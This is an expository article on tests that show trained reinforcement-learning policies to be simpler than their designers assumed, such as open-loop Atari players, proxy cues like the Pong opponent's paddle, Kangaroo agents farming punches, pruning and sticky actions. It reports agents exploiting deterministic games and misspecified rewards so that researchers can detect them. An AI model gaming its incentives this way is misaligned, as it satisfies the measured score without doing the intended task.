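# Detecting when a trained policy is far simpler than its designers assumed

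## What it means for a policy to be simpler than its designers assumed

In machine learning, a policy is the rule that maps a system's observations to its actions. The rule is usually a neural network, which can have from a few thousand to many billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can read it the way a programmer reads code. Designers therefore tend to infer the rule from the task. If a robot has a camera and sorts parcels well, they assume that it sorts by sight. Tests sometimes reveal a much simpler rule, such as a fixed sequence of moves, a switch between two settings, or a response to a single cue that happened to accompany the right answer during training. The simpler rule may point to a fault in the reward or the training data, or it may be harmless, and telling which requires care about exactly what the test found.

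### The vocabulary, with a sorting arm

In a simple example, a robot arm at the end of a conveyor belt sorts parcels of four colours into four bins, one for each colour. The arm's observation is the camera image, its action is to drop a parcel into one of the bins, and the designers' software gives it one point of reward for each parcel in the right bin. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the general case. An agent keeps an internal state, the policy chooses an action based on that state, the environment returns a new observation, and the agent updates its state. The best policy is the one with the highest expected sum of rewards. When the observation reveals everything relevant about the environment, the agent's state and the environment's state are the same, and S can denote both.

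Designers have two main ways to train such an arm. In reinforcement learning, the arm tries actions, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. In imitation learning, an expert demonstrates the task, and the policy learns from the gap between the arm's behaviour and the demonstrations (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). The simplest version, behavioural cloning, trains the policy to predict what the expert did from what the expert saw.

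An incentive is what the training signal rewards, given the environment or data used in training, so it can change even when the reward formula doesn't. Suppose the parcels that a robot arm sorts always arrive in the order red, blue, green, yellow. An arm with its camera covered can then earn full reward by dropping parcels into bins one, two, three and four in turn. This is an open-loop policy, meaning that its actions depend only on the time step and not on observations. If the designers wanted an arm that sorts by colour, the incentive is misspecified, because a policy can satisfy it without doing what they wanted.

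### Four findings that are easy to confuse

Saying that a system "doesn't really use" an input, such as its camera, can loosely describe four different situations, and each needs different evidence. The policy may ignore the input. It may react to the input but gain nothing from it. It may use a proxy cue, an input that can replace the intended one because the two agree during training. Or some simpler policy might score just as well, whatever the trained one does.

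*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind report, gives a clear example of a policy that ignores an input. Two agents were trained in a small grid world where a reward lay behind a door that a key could open. One agent trained only with the door closed. In tests it picked up the key with probability 0.998 when the door was closed and 0.996 when it was open, so the state of the door made almost no difference to that choice. The other agent, trained with both closed and open doors, picked up the key with probability 0.998 when the door was closed and 0.513 when it was open. The agent that ignored the door still reached the reward slightly more often, with probability 0.991 against 0.977, and no one could have told from those scores which agent responded to the door.

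The same pair shows that an agent can react to an input without benefiting from it. The door-sensitive agent changed its behaviour with the door but did not succeed more often. It may have saved time, since its training objective gave less weight to later rewards and a needless trip to the key delays the reward, but success rates do not measure that. Similarly, if the arm on the conveyor belt swung faster when the hall lights were bright, dimming the lights would change its movements but not its score. The arm would be using its light reading only in the sense that it reacts to it. To find out whether an input is useful, a tester has to measure the score as well as the behaviour.

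To study a proxy cue, Déletang and colleagues built a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at one end of the crossbar and a floor of either grass or sand. Agent A trained in mazes where the floor type always indicated which side the pill was on. Agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and pill side. In mazes where floor and pill matched, both agents went to the pill about 99 times in 100. When the pill's position no longer depended on the floor, agent B still found it with probability 0.996. Agent A went left for a left-hand pill with probability 0.536 and right for a right-hand pill with probability 0.473, as expected from a rule that follows the floor when the floor matches the pill only half the time. Both agents had the same reward and differed only in their training mazes. In agent A's mazes, following the floor led to the pill as reliably as seeking the pill itself.

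Policies trained by imitation can also rely on proxy cues. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) gives the example of a network trained to copy a human driver from camera images that include the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the human brakes, so the network can predict braking from the light and achieve a low training error. On the road, it brakes only when the light is already on. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine deliberately induced the same fault in several video games by drawing a symbol for the previous action on the screen. In Pong, the resulting policy predicted the expert's moves on held-out demonstrations better than a policy trained without the symbol, but it played worse. A good score on held-out data therefore doesn't rule out this fault, because the cue matches the right action there too.

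The remaining finding, that a simpler policy would do as well, is more about the task than the network. On the belt with the fixed colour order, a trained arm might read colours even though a timer would work as well. The camera's value of information, which is the best achievable training score with the camera minus the best achievable without it, is then zero even if the arm uses the camera. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) looked for simple substitutes by fitting roughly 40,000 smaller policies, including decision trees and linear rules, to the behaviour of networks that already played well. One of these policies, for getting a car up a hill, computes three weighted sums of two numbers and takes the action with the largest sum. The small policies almost always matched the original networks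 on classic control tasks like this one, but on average they did not on simulated robots and Atari games. A match shows that a short rule is enough for the task, but the original network may still compute something more elaborate.

### Measuring dependence in bits

Information theory offers a way to state how closely a policy's actions follow the state. Entropy measures how varied the actions are: H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), in bits. Conditional entropy, H(A|S), is the average variety that remains once one knows the state. Mutual information, I(S;A), is the number of bits that the state reveals about the action. The three quantities fit together exactly:

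H(A) = I(S;A) + H(A|S)

Suppose the four parcel colours are equally likely. An arm that always uses bin one has no variety in its actions, so both terms of the sum are zero. An arm that picks one of four bins at random takes each action with probability one quarter, so H(A) = 4 × ¼ × 2 = 2 bits, and knowing the colour removes none of that variety. An arm that gives each colour its own bin also has two bits of variety, but knowing the colour removes all of it. A two-valued switch, which sends two colours to bin one and the other two to bin two, has one bit of variety, and knowing the colour removes all of that too.

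| Policy | Variety of actions (bits) | Revealed by the state | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same bin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A random bin | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Two colours to one bin, two to another | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Each colour its own bin | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Mutual information is the same for the frozen arm and the random one, so telling them apart requires the leftover term, H(A|S). Two bits of mutual information also don't guarantee that an arm sorts well. An arm that puts red parcels in the blue bin, blue in the green, green in the yellow and yellow in the red also has 2 + 0, but it gets no reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023) uses another consequence of the identity. A deterministic policy always gives the same action in the same state, so H(A|S) is zero and mutual information equals the entropy of the actions. Counting how often each action occurs is then enough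 to estimate it.

In *Mutual Information Tracks Policy Coherence in Reinforcement Learning*, Reid, Hafez and Nazeri (2025) measured the entropy of states and actions, and the mutual information between them, while a simulated robot arm learned to reach for a target. They sorted states into 1,000 bins and actions into 343, and counted combinations over 200,000 training steps. The mutual information rose from 0.84 to 2.83 bits. State entropy rose from 3.39 to 4.44 bits, while action entropy fell from 8.37 bits, close to the maximum for 343 actions, to 6.68. So the arm met more varied situations, used a narrower set of commands, and tied those commands more closely to the situation.

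Reid and colleagues call the final policy nearly deterministic because the 2.83 bits of mutual information between state and action are about 64 per cent of the state entropy. That ratio measures how much of the state could be recovered from the action. Determinism depends on how much of the action entropy the state explains, which is only 42 per cent (2.83 of 6.68 bits), leaving 3.85 bits unexplained. Some of this remainder probably comes from the method, since the counts include exploratory actions from early in training and one coarse bin can hold states that call for different actions. The starting value of 0.84 bits is also likely to be too high, because mutual information tends to be overestimated when there are few samples per bin. The detailed figures come from one run of four, though the other three showed the same pattern. The rise in mutual information looks solid, but the exact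 number of bits depends a good deal on the binning. Language models need other estimates because they have far too many possible outputs to sort into bins.

The entropy left in the actions once the state is known, H(A|S), can come entirely from information missing from the recorded state. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025) considers a human demonstrator who can see an object that the robot's camera cannot. The demonstrator's actions then vary for a good reason, Z, that the recorded state omits, so H(A|S) is at least I(A;Z|S), the information Z adds about the actions once the state is known.

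I(A;Z|S) is a conditional mutual information, a measure that can also isolate one input among several. For an input X and the other inputs Z, I(X;A|Z) = H(A|Z) − H(A|X,Z) is the number of bits X reveals about the action to someone who already knows Z. Suppose the arm drops a parcel to the left when exactly one of two lamps is lit, and each lamp is independently lit half the time. Either lamp alone reveals nothing about the action, but it reveals one bit once the other is known. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, use the same relation to show how simpler measures of influence can miss a real effect. They also show that the conditional measure fails when X is an exact copy of Z, because I(X;A|Z) is then zero even if X strongly drives the action. For example, an arm that sorts perfectly by colour would get a zero for colour if every parcel also carried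 a barcode that always matched its colour.

### Why a test has to change the input

On the belt with the fixed colour order, an arm that reads colours and an arm that merely counts with its lens cap on both show two bits of mutual information between state and action, because over a long run each colour turns up a quarter of the time and always goes into its own bin. The time step determines the colour and, in the counting arm, the action as well. Janzing and colleagues describe the general problem with this measure, which is that a common cause can make it positive when neither variable influences the other. Conditioning on the time step does not distinguish the arms, because the colour is fixed at each step and the mutual information falls to zero for both. Video games can also have a fixed order of events. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues,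 2017) reports that every game in the original Atari test environment starts in the same state and that a given sequence of actions always leads to the same outcome.

If the parcels are shuffled, the arm that reads colours keeps its two bits and its full score, while the counting arm falls to zero bits and gets one parcel in four right. Causal notation distinguishes observation from intervention. P(A | S = s) describes the actions when s happens to occur, and P(A | do(S = s)) describes the actions when an experimenter sets S to s, overriding whatever would otherwise have determined it. For agent A in the grass-and-sand maze, the probability of turning left for a left-hand pill was 0.996 under observation and 0.536 under intervention.

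An intervention can also reveal a cue that the policy creates by its own movements. In another maze, Déletang and colleagues showed agents a floor tile at the start of a corridor that indicated which way to turn at the end. One agent had no internal memory, but still turned correctly with probability 0.990 after one tile and 0.977 after the other. It walked along a different wall depending on the tile, so its position stored which way to turn. When the researchers pushed it across to the other wall, those probabilities fell to 0.107 and 0.004. An agent with a working memory stayed at 0.996 after the same push.

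An intervention provides evidence only about the variable that the experimenter changed, over the range that the experimenter tried. Déletang and colleagues could spot the floor type by eye in a toy maze, but they do not expect that to be possible in general. Finding the right thing to change takes ingenuity and a lot of labour. The results of crude changes can also be hard to interpret. When a policy fails on a blacked-out image, the main cause may be that the image is unlike anything in the training data, rather than the loss of information.

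Researchers use five broad families of test, some of which intervene on the policy or its inputs while others only suggest where to intervene:

- Input ablation blanks, shuffles or masks one input to see whether behaviour or score changes.
- A counterfactual test changes one fact about the situation, such as an object's position, so that two candidate rules predict different actions.
- A saliency map is a picture of which parts of an input most affect a network's output; Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested such maps on Atari games and recommend them as a source of hypotheses only.
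- A surrogate policy is a small readable model, such as a decision tree or a state machine, that reproduces a network's behaviour; Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, catalogues dozens of ways to build one.
- Masking of internal pathways leaves the input alone and cuts the connections inside the network that carry its signal.

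## Atari players that do not need to see the screen

A surrogate policy is sometimes so small that a reader can see at once which inputs it uses. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) built surrogates for six neural networks that each played a different Atari game. The networks' only input was the screen image, but the surrogates for Freeway and Bowling chose every action without using it and scored as well as the original networks.

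### Turning a network into a state machine

The six networks are recurrent, which means that they carry a memory from one step to the next. At each step, a network condenses the screen image into a set of features, f, and uses them to update its memory, h, which here consists of 32 numbers. The memory determines the action:

h(t+1) = δ(f(t), h(t)) and a(t) = π(h(t))

The numbers in h vary continuously, so there is no list of memory states to inspect. A finite-state machine does have such a list. In the type that Koul and colleagues used, a Moore machine, each state has one action attached, and a table gives the next state for each combination of current state and observation. The conversion takes four steps:

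1. Train two autoencoders, one on the memory values and one on the image features that occur during play. An autoencoder is a network that squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and then tries to reconstruct it. Here each unit in the middle layer can only be −1, 0 or 1, so every memory and every image receives a discrete code.
2. Insert both autoencoders into the original network, so that the memory and the features pass through these codes at every step. If the score drops, train the combined network further to match the original's action probabilities.
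3. Let the combined network play, and record which memory code follows each combination of memory code and observation code, and with which action. These records fill in the machine's table.
4. Minimize the machine by merging states that behave alike and observations that have the same effect.

Koul and colleagues first checked the method on artificial tasks for which they knew the smallest correct machine. In a task called Blind, the observations carry no information and the agent has to count steps. The method correctly returned a machine with ten states and a single observation. It found the exact machine in eleven of twelve attempts across three such tasks and four combinations of code sizes.

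In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a road full of cars. The extracted machine had one state and one observation, always pressed Up, and scored 21, the same as the network. The Bowling machine also had only one observation. It played a fixed opening sequence and then repeated a loop, using 24 or 33 states depending on the size of the code, and matched the network's score of 60. A log of actions would have revealed the Freeway policy, but the Bowling loop is hard to spot by watching the game.

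The evidence for these two games is strong because inserting the autoencoders effectively ablated the input. Every screen received the same code, so the rest of the network got identical features at every step, yet the score did not change, even without further training.

The smallest Pong machine had three memory states and ten observations, and it still won every point. Its next state depended only on the current observation. The machine was therefore a short list of rules from image to action, and Koul and colleagues concluded that the network was purely reactive and did not need its memory.

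The Breakout and Space Invaders surrogates are less reliable. In Breakout, the network scored 773, while the best surrogate scored 423. The autoencoders had not captured a rare but crucial moment, after the first wall of bricks is gone, when the player must press the fire button to continue.

### What a single action can earn

An older baseline makes the Freeway result less surprising. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the software that made Atari games a standard test, and compared five learning methods with some deliberately crude players. One of these players held a single action throughout the game, and the researchers reported the best action's score. In Freeway it scored 21.0, while the best learning method scored 19.1. A player that held one action 95 per cent of the time and otherwise acted at random scored 22.5.

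Crude players also did well in games other than Freeway. The learning methods beat them in only 40 of 55 games. In Centipede, repeating one fixed action scored 16,527 points, against 8,804 for the best learner. In Journey Escape, doing nothing lost no points and scored zero, while the best learner scored −8,441. Later methods are far stronger, but comparing a policy with these crude players is still a quick first check.

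These results are of three kinds. In Pong, the best fixed action loses every point, so a perfect score requires well-timed moves. In Bowling, the best fixed action scores 30, half of what the fixed sequence scored. The sequence also beat the score of about 42 that Koul and colleagues quote for two well-known agents, so a good fixed sequence is evidently enough to do well in Bowling. In Freeway, better play is possible. A network called DQN scored about 32 there in tests by Machado and colleagues, roughly 50% more than always pressing Up. The Freeway network had therefore learned a mediocre policy even though its reward favoured better play, which suggests a failure of learning more than a misspecified reward. Freeway can be difficult to learn, since the published score for a recurrent agent trained with the same algorithm was 0.1.

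### Deleting branches to see whether they matter

A minimized machine is small but can be hard to interpret. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that minimization merged situations that a person would consider quite different. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, a single state could include both a frame from the start of the game, when the board is full of rewards, and one from near the end, when few are left. They therefore started with the full machine, which often had more than a thousand states, and simplified it in ways that kept its decisions visible.

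The first simplifications affect only the diagram. A long run of states with no branches becomes one arrow, labelled with its length. Parallel arrows between the same two states become one arrow, and a loop the machine follows only once per visit becomes part of the sequence. The start and end of a game, when the player's actions have no effect, can also shrink to one arrow. The remaining states are the decision points, where the next state depends on the observation.

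To find out what a branch responds to, the researchers take two screens that send the machine down different branches. They then use a technique called differential attention to divide the difference between the two screens' codes among the pixels. If f(o₁) and f(o₂) are the values of one feature for the two screens, just before rounding to −1, 0 or 1, each pixel i receives a share Sᵢ such that

Σ Sᵢ = f(o₁) − f(o₂)

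The largest shares show which parts of the screen separate the branches, but not whether the separation helps the player. Functional pruning tests whether it does. Suppose a decision point has three branches, which the machine takes 2, 5 and 14 times. The procedure deletes the branch taken twice, sends the machine down the most frequent branch instead, and replays the game. If the score holds up, the procedure keeps the deletion and tries the same with the branch taken five times. If it can delete that branch too, the machine's next step from that state no longer depends on the screen. A machine with no decision points left is an open-loop policy.

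Danesh and colleagues applied this to seven Atari games and three control tasks, using two sizes of code for each. The scores below are for the smaller code.

| Task | Decision points before pruning (smaller / larger code) | After pruning | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 5 / 5 | 0 / 0 | 60, 60 |
| Boxing | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 100, 100 |
| Breakout | 4 / 5 | 0 / 0 | 404, 404 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 43 / 34 | 0 / 0 | 3060, 3060 |
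| Pong | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 21, 21 |
| Seaquest | 46 / 18 | 0 / 0 | 2580, 2580 |
| Space Invaders | 102 / 35 | 0 / 0 | 1820, 1820 |
| Acrobot | 9 / 79 | 2 / 2 | −77.1, −80.7 |
| CartPole | 6 / 7 | 2 / 2 | 500, 500 |
| Lunar Lander | 195 / 249 | 184 / 230 | 180.4, 172.2 |

All seven Atari machines ended up open-loop with no loss of score. The number of decision points they had beforehand is less informative because it depends heavily on the size of the code. Space Invaders, for example, had 102 with one size and 35 with the other.

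Pong provides the clearest example of an unnecessary branch. The network won each point with much the same shot. After the simplifications, its machine had one decision point, which it reached once per round and from which it could enter any of three loops. The screens that led to different loops looked almost identical, and differential attention picked out the ball and the tips of the paddles. The ball starts from a very slightly different position in odd and even rounds, and the network had learned a separate but equally good routine for each. A saliency map highlighting the ball and paddle tips might have wrongly suggested that the network was planning its shot. Pruning removed all but one loop, and the machine still won every point. Danesh and colleagues compare this to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes to a shop by checking whether the temperature is an odd or even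 number.

In the control tasks, the starting position varies at random, and observations proved necessary. In CartPole, the player balances a pole on a moving cart. The pruned machine pushes left until the pole's velocity passes a threshold, then pushes right. It uses both the pole's velocity and its angle to decide whether to switch back. In Lunar Lander, pruning removed only 11 of the 195 decision points and lowered the score by a few points. These results suggest that a pruned machine still uses observations when the task requires them.

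### Why a deterministic game cannot settle the question

Koul and colleagues found a Pong policy that needs the screen but no memory, while Danesh and colleagues found one that does not need the screen, only its place in a sequence. Both descriptions can be correct because both studies used deterministic versions of the games, where the same actions always produce the same outcome.

If the policy is deterministic too, every playthrough is the same film, frame by frame. The frame number determines the image. As long as no image recurs at a moment that calls for a different action, the image also determines the action. A player that goes by the image and one that goes by the frame number are then as hard to tell apart as the colour-reading and counting arms on the conveyor belt, until a disturbance puts an unexpected image on the screen. (Atari emulators have not always been perfectly deterministic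 in practice, as *Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games* (2021) points out, but the exceptions come from bugs.)

Minimization can hide this ambiguity. Before minimization, Koul's Pong machines had about 380 states and 370 observations, so a full table would have around 140,000 entries. Ordinary play fills in only a small part of it. The minimization algorithm was designed for incomplete tables and can merge states whenever their recorded entries do not conflict. A rule that appears to hold from every state may therefore have been observed from only a few. Minimized machines for the same game can also differ. In Bowling, Koul's had one observation, while those of Danesh and colleagues had 12 or 19, yet all of them scored 60.

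Danesh and colleagues raise an obvious objection to their own result. Every deterministic game has an open-loop solution, because one can record a good player's button presses and replay them. They answer that a network won't necessarily learn such a solution, and most of their networks did learn to branch on what was on the screen. The pruning experiments showed that those branches did not serve a general strategy, though one might have expected them to.

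That answer is only partly convincing. The experiments show that the branches earned no points under the test conditions, which could not have been known in advance. They do not show how the networks would have performed if the ball had come from somewhere else. In a game that never varies, a recording could replace even a policy with excellent reactions. The seven zeros in the table are therefore better evidence about what the games require than about what the networks can do. An appendix to the study supports this reading. Agents trained with a stronger algorithm, R2D2, scored about 380,000 in Seaquest instead of 2,580, and pruning still reduced their machines to open-loop policies.

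If designers want a player that responds to the screen, a deterministic game therefore misspecifies the incentive in the same way as the belt with the fixed colour order.

### Making the game unpredictable

Machado and colleagues demonstrated the problem using the Brute, an algorithm designed to exploit determinism. It stores past games as a branching tree of actions and observations and mostly follows the best path found so far, with occasional random moves to look for a better one. It learns nothing that carries over from one path to another. In the deterministic version of Asterix, it scored 6,909, about twice DQN's 3,501.

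Their remedy is known as sticky actions. At every step, the game ignores the player's new action with probability 0.25 and repeats the previous one:

A(t) = the chosen action, with probability 0.75; the previous action, with probability 0.25

Sticky actions only slightly disturb a player that watches the screen, since it can correct itself at the next step, but they ruin a memorized sequence. If a plan involves twenty changes of action, the chance that all of them take effect on time is 0.75²⁰, or about three in a thousand. When sticky actions were added, the Brute's score fell from 6,909 to 308 in Asterix and from 1,432 to 148 in Space Invaders. DQN's score changed much less, from 3,501 to 3,123 in Asterix and from 673 to 687 in Space Invaders.

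Machado and colleagues considered several alternatives. The simplest is to have the player do nothing for a random number of steps at the start of each game. This stops the crudest scripts from working, but the game is still deterministic after the start, so methods like the Brute still do well. Replacing some of the player's actions with random ones disrupts scripts throughout the game, but can also be unfair to a competent player. In Q*bert, for example, one wrong move can send the character off the edge of the pyramid.

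Sticky actions also fail to detect a policy that always presses Up, because the repeated action is the same. Random waiting at the start doesn't detect it in Freeway either. A good score with sticky actions is therefore evidence against a precisely timed script, but it doesn't prove that a policy uses the screen. Blanking the screen or comparing the policy with the best single action is a better test for Freeway.

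When Danesh and colleagues applied their method to Atari games with randomness, it did not produce readable machines. Playthroughs shared some states, but most states appeared in only one. The researchers suggest that the encoding may be too crude, or that the networks may store many memorized sequences and play whichever best fits the current screen. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025) reports something similar in robot policies that replay action sequences from their training data. The experiments do not show which explanation is right, so the finding of open-loop play does not extend to the randomized games.

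Methods for extracting machines have since improved. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that the number of possible codes in Koul's design grows exponentially with the number of units. With 64 three-valued units, there are about 3 × 10³⁰ possible codes. The design also cannot represent random changes of memory, and its training relies on biased estimates. Their version lets the user choose the number of memory states in advance. On large planning problems with hidden information, machines with three memory states performed nearly as well as the networks they imitated. In one pursuit problem, the machine succeeded with probability 0.84, compared with 0.85 for the network. Software can also calculate such a machine's expected performance exactly, which isn't generally feasible for the original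 network.

A policy with three memory states can still be complex, because its actions also depend on the current observation, and the pursuit problem has about 158,000 possible observations. Extraction also became harder when a single policy had to work across many variants of a task. In one such case, the surrogate matched the network again after the researchers removed the limit on memory states, so the smaller surrogate had left out memory that the network was using.

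### How many decisions matter at all

A policy can depend on the screen and still make few decisions that matter. Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Ranking Policy Decisions* by replacing some of a policy's choices with a default action, usually repeating its last action. They ran many games, using the default in a random selection of states each time, and marked each game as a pass or a fail by its score. A state ranks highly if games tend to fail when the default replaces the policy there. The method comes from software testing, where engineers look for a bug by checking which lines run most often in failed tests.

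To check the ranking, the researchers built pruned policies that kept the original choices only in the highest-ranked states. They then found the smallest share of states needed to recover 90 per cent of the original score.

| Game | States that keep the original policy | Steps that use the original policy | Steps with a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 31% | 22% | 69% |
| Pong | 21% | 42% | 78% |
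| Breakout | 10% | 54% | 99% |
| Space Invaders | 30% | 93% | 100% |
| Star Gunner | 40% | 99% | 100% |

The share of steps is more informative than the share of states. In Star Gunner, 60 per cent of the states can switch to the default, but play rarely reaches them, so the original policy still makes 99 per cent of the moves. In Pong and CartPole, though, the default can make most of the moves. Using random actions as the default gave similar or slightly worse results.

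The method needs a good way to group similar screens, because an Atari game has too many possible images to rank individually. Pouget and colleagues shrank the images to 18 by 14 pixels and reduced their shades of grey. This was too crude for six games, in which no pruned policy reached the 90 per cent mark. When they described Breakout by the positions of the ball and paddle instead, the share of steps that needed the original policy fell from 54 to 41 per cent.

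These figures measure something different from functional pruning. A pruned Pong policy still needs the screen to recognize the important moments. The default actions also lead the game into situations that a plain replay would never reach, and the ranking covers those situations too. Always pressing Up in Freeway is an extreme case by either measure, because repeating the last action after the first press reproduces the whole policy.

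Later work measures how much each moment matters. *RICE* (2024) describes StateMask, a method that trains a second network to find the steps where random actions leave the final reward unchanged. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) defines the criticality of a moment as the expected loss of reward if n random actions replace the policy's own from that point. In Pong, criticality is low while the ball is far away and high just before the ball reaches the paddle. The paper also estimates a safety margin, the number of random actions a player can take before the expected loss exceeds a chosen limit. For an agent playing Beamrider, a shooting game, 47 per cent of its losses came in the 5 per cent of moments with the smallest margins.

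## A Pong player that watches the opponent's paddle instead of the ball

Sticky actions prevent a player from winning Pong with a memorized sequence of moves, as the open-loop policy did in the deterministic game, but they don't force it to watch the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) reports that a strong player trained with sticky actions could largely ignore the ball. It followed the opponent's paddle, which the game keeps roughly level with the ball.

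### An agent with readable steps

The researchers noticed this because they had built agents whose intermediate steps a person can read. The design is called a concept bottleneck. All the information that reaches the final decision has to pass through a layer of quantities with plain meanings, such as an object's position. Their agents work in three steps:

1. An extractor lists the objects on the screen, with each one's type, current and previous position, size, colour and orientation.
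2. A fixed set of functions turns this list into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. An action selector chooses the action from the relations.

The action selector is first a small neural network trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The researchers then distil the network into a surrogate policy, here a decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. They used the VIPER algorithm, which lets the tree play, records what the network would have done in each situation, and refits the tree to those records. It gives more weight to situations where a mistake would do more harm.

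The relations matter because each question in a tree compares one quantity with one threshold, so a tree, unlike a neural network, can't easily work out a distance from two positions. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the trees did worse in six of nine games, but neural selectors did much worse in only one. The extractor is less realistic because it read the objects' positions from the game's memory, not from the image. When the researchers hid 5 per cent of the objects at random and added errors of about three pixels to the positions, neural selectors still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo.

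In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the tree agents averaged 17.2 and an ordinary image network averaged 16.4. The tree's questions, however, were mainly about the vertical distance between the two paddles. If y is an object's height on the screen, the rule works for a simple reason:

y(opponent) ≈ y(ball), so y(opponent) − y(own paddle) ≈ y(ball) − y(own paddle)

To measure how closely the opponent's paddle follows the ball, the researchers ran a random player for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of both every ten frames. The correlation was 99.6 per cent. A strong player's rallies look different because the opponent's paddle has to fall behind the ball whenever the opponent misses, but the ball is then moving away from the player, who has nothing to do. The paddle may even be a more reliable signal than the ball, which flickers on the screen.

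### Hiding the opponent and holding it still

A tree shows which quantities an agent uses, but an ordinary image network has no tree to inspect. Delfosse and colleagues tested both kinds of agent by changing the game. In one version, the opponent played normally but was invisible. Tree agents and image networks trained on the ordinary game both fell to about −21, the level of random play. In the other version, the opponent stopped moving after each return, so its paddle no longer showed where the ball was.

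Hiding the opponent is a weaker test than holding it still, since the unfamiliar image alone could make a network fail. Holding the opponent still leaves all three objects on the screen and breaks only the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) ran this test on more players in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. While the ball travels towards the player, their software keeps resetting the opponent's height in the game's memory to its previous value.

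| Player | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| Human volunteers | −15.2 | −12.2 |
| Random play | −20.6 | −20.6 |

Five of the six algorithms, including the DQN variants M-DQN, i-DQN and C51, went from winning to losing badly against an opponent that had become easier to beat. They still did somewhat better than random play, so the networks may use the ball to some extent. The sixth, IMPALA, which learns from many games running in parallel, barely changed. Two PPO players whose input had the background masked out, leaving only the game's objects, also held up well and scored 12. Learners therefore don't always come to depend on the proxy cue, even though it is available in Pong.

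The evidence is strongest for the tree agents, because their rule can be read directly. The test shows that the image networks need a moving opponent to play well, but it doesn't show that they compute the distance between the paddles as the trees do.

Deleting the opponent from the list of objects and retraining fixed the problem. The new agents averaged 17.5 in the ordinary game, as good as before, and also played well when the opponent was invisible. The second result is unsurprising, because hiding the opponent doesn't change the input of an agent that never receives its position. The ordinary score is more informative because it shows that knowing the opponent's position added almost nothing to performance. An agent could win without it by returning steep shots that the opponent struggles to reach.

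### Why the saliency maps looked reassuring

Researchers had been looking at saliency maps of Pong players for years. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made theirs by blurring one small patch of the current image at a time and measuring how much the network's action scores changed. If I is the original image, I′ is the image with a blur around position (i, j), and π gives the action scores, the saliency of that position is

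S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Greydanus and colleagues' Pong player won more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. After watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But the maps showed that the player was sensitive to little except its own paddle while the ball approached, and to the ball after the shot. They concluded that it was exploiting the game's determinism with a precise series of moves and had overfitted to this opponent.

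Delfosse and colleagues got a different result from their own image networks. The networks' performance collapsed when the opponent disappeared, even though the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope for in a player that tracks the ball and aims past its opponent.

Neither kind of map could have identified the rule, because a map assigns one number to each place on the screen and the rule relates two places. Blurring the opponent's paddle changes the output whether the player moves level with the opponent or aims away from it, and squaring the difference removes the direction of the change. A dark area is also hard to interpret. The player in the earlier study had a memory and the blur affected only the current frame, so the network could still have used the ball's position from earlier frames.

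Saliency maps can work well when a proxy cue is somewhere a good player has no reason to look. Greydanus and colleagues added a row of pixels to the top of the screen that showed which move an expert would make, and trained networks to copy the expert. Control networks got random pixels in the same place. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the maps showed a clear difference in all three games they tried. They also asked 31 students which of two Breakout players had the more robust strategy. The share who chose the control network rose from 35.5 per cent with plain video to 58.1 per cent with saliency maps. In Pong, however, the proxy cue is the opponent's paddle, which a good player might well watch.

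Atrey and colleagues found that researchers seldom test their interpretations of saliency maps. They collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used the maps as evidence, and only three had any further experimental support. Their own example is from Breakout, where agents are said to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks. One agent's saliency map was bright at the tunnel. When they mirrored the wall of bricks, which moved the tunnel to the other side, the bright area did not move with it. The agent had therefore not learned to look for tunnels in general.

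Their explanation is that a blur changes the pixels without changing the situation in the game, which produces an image the game would never draw. They recommend turning a map into a claim that could be shown to be false, such as "the player steers the ball towards any gap in the bricks", and then testing it by moving the objects in the game itself. Holding the Pong opponent still is one such test.

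### Kangaroo and the wrong reward

The tree agents also exposed a different kind of fault. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo starts on the bottom floor and has to climb to the top to rescue her joey from monkeys. She also earns points for punching monkeys, and over a whole game these add up to more than the points for climbing, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch.

Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress towards the joey. Their code rewards the agent for moving left on some floors and right on the others, following the zigzag route to the top, and gives a smaller reward for moving up. Agents trained with this reward completed the level every time.

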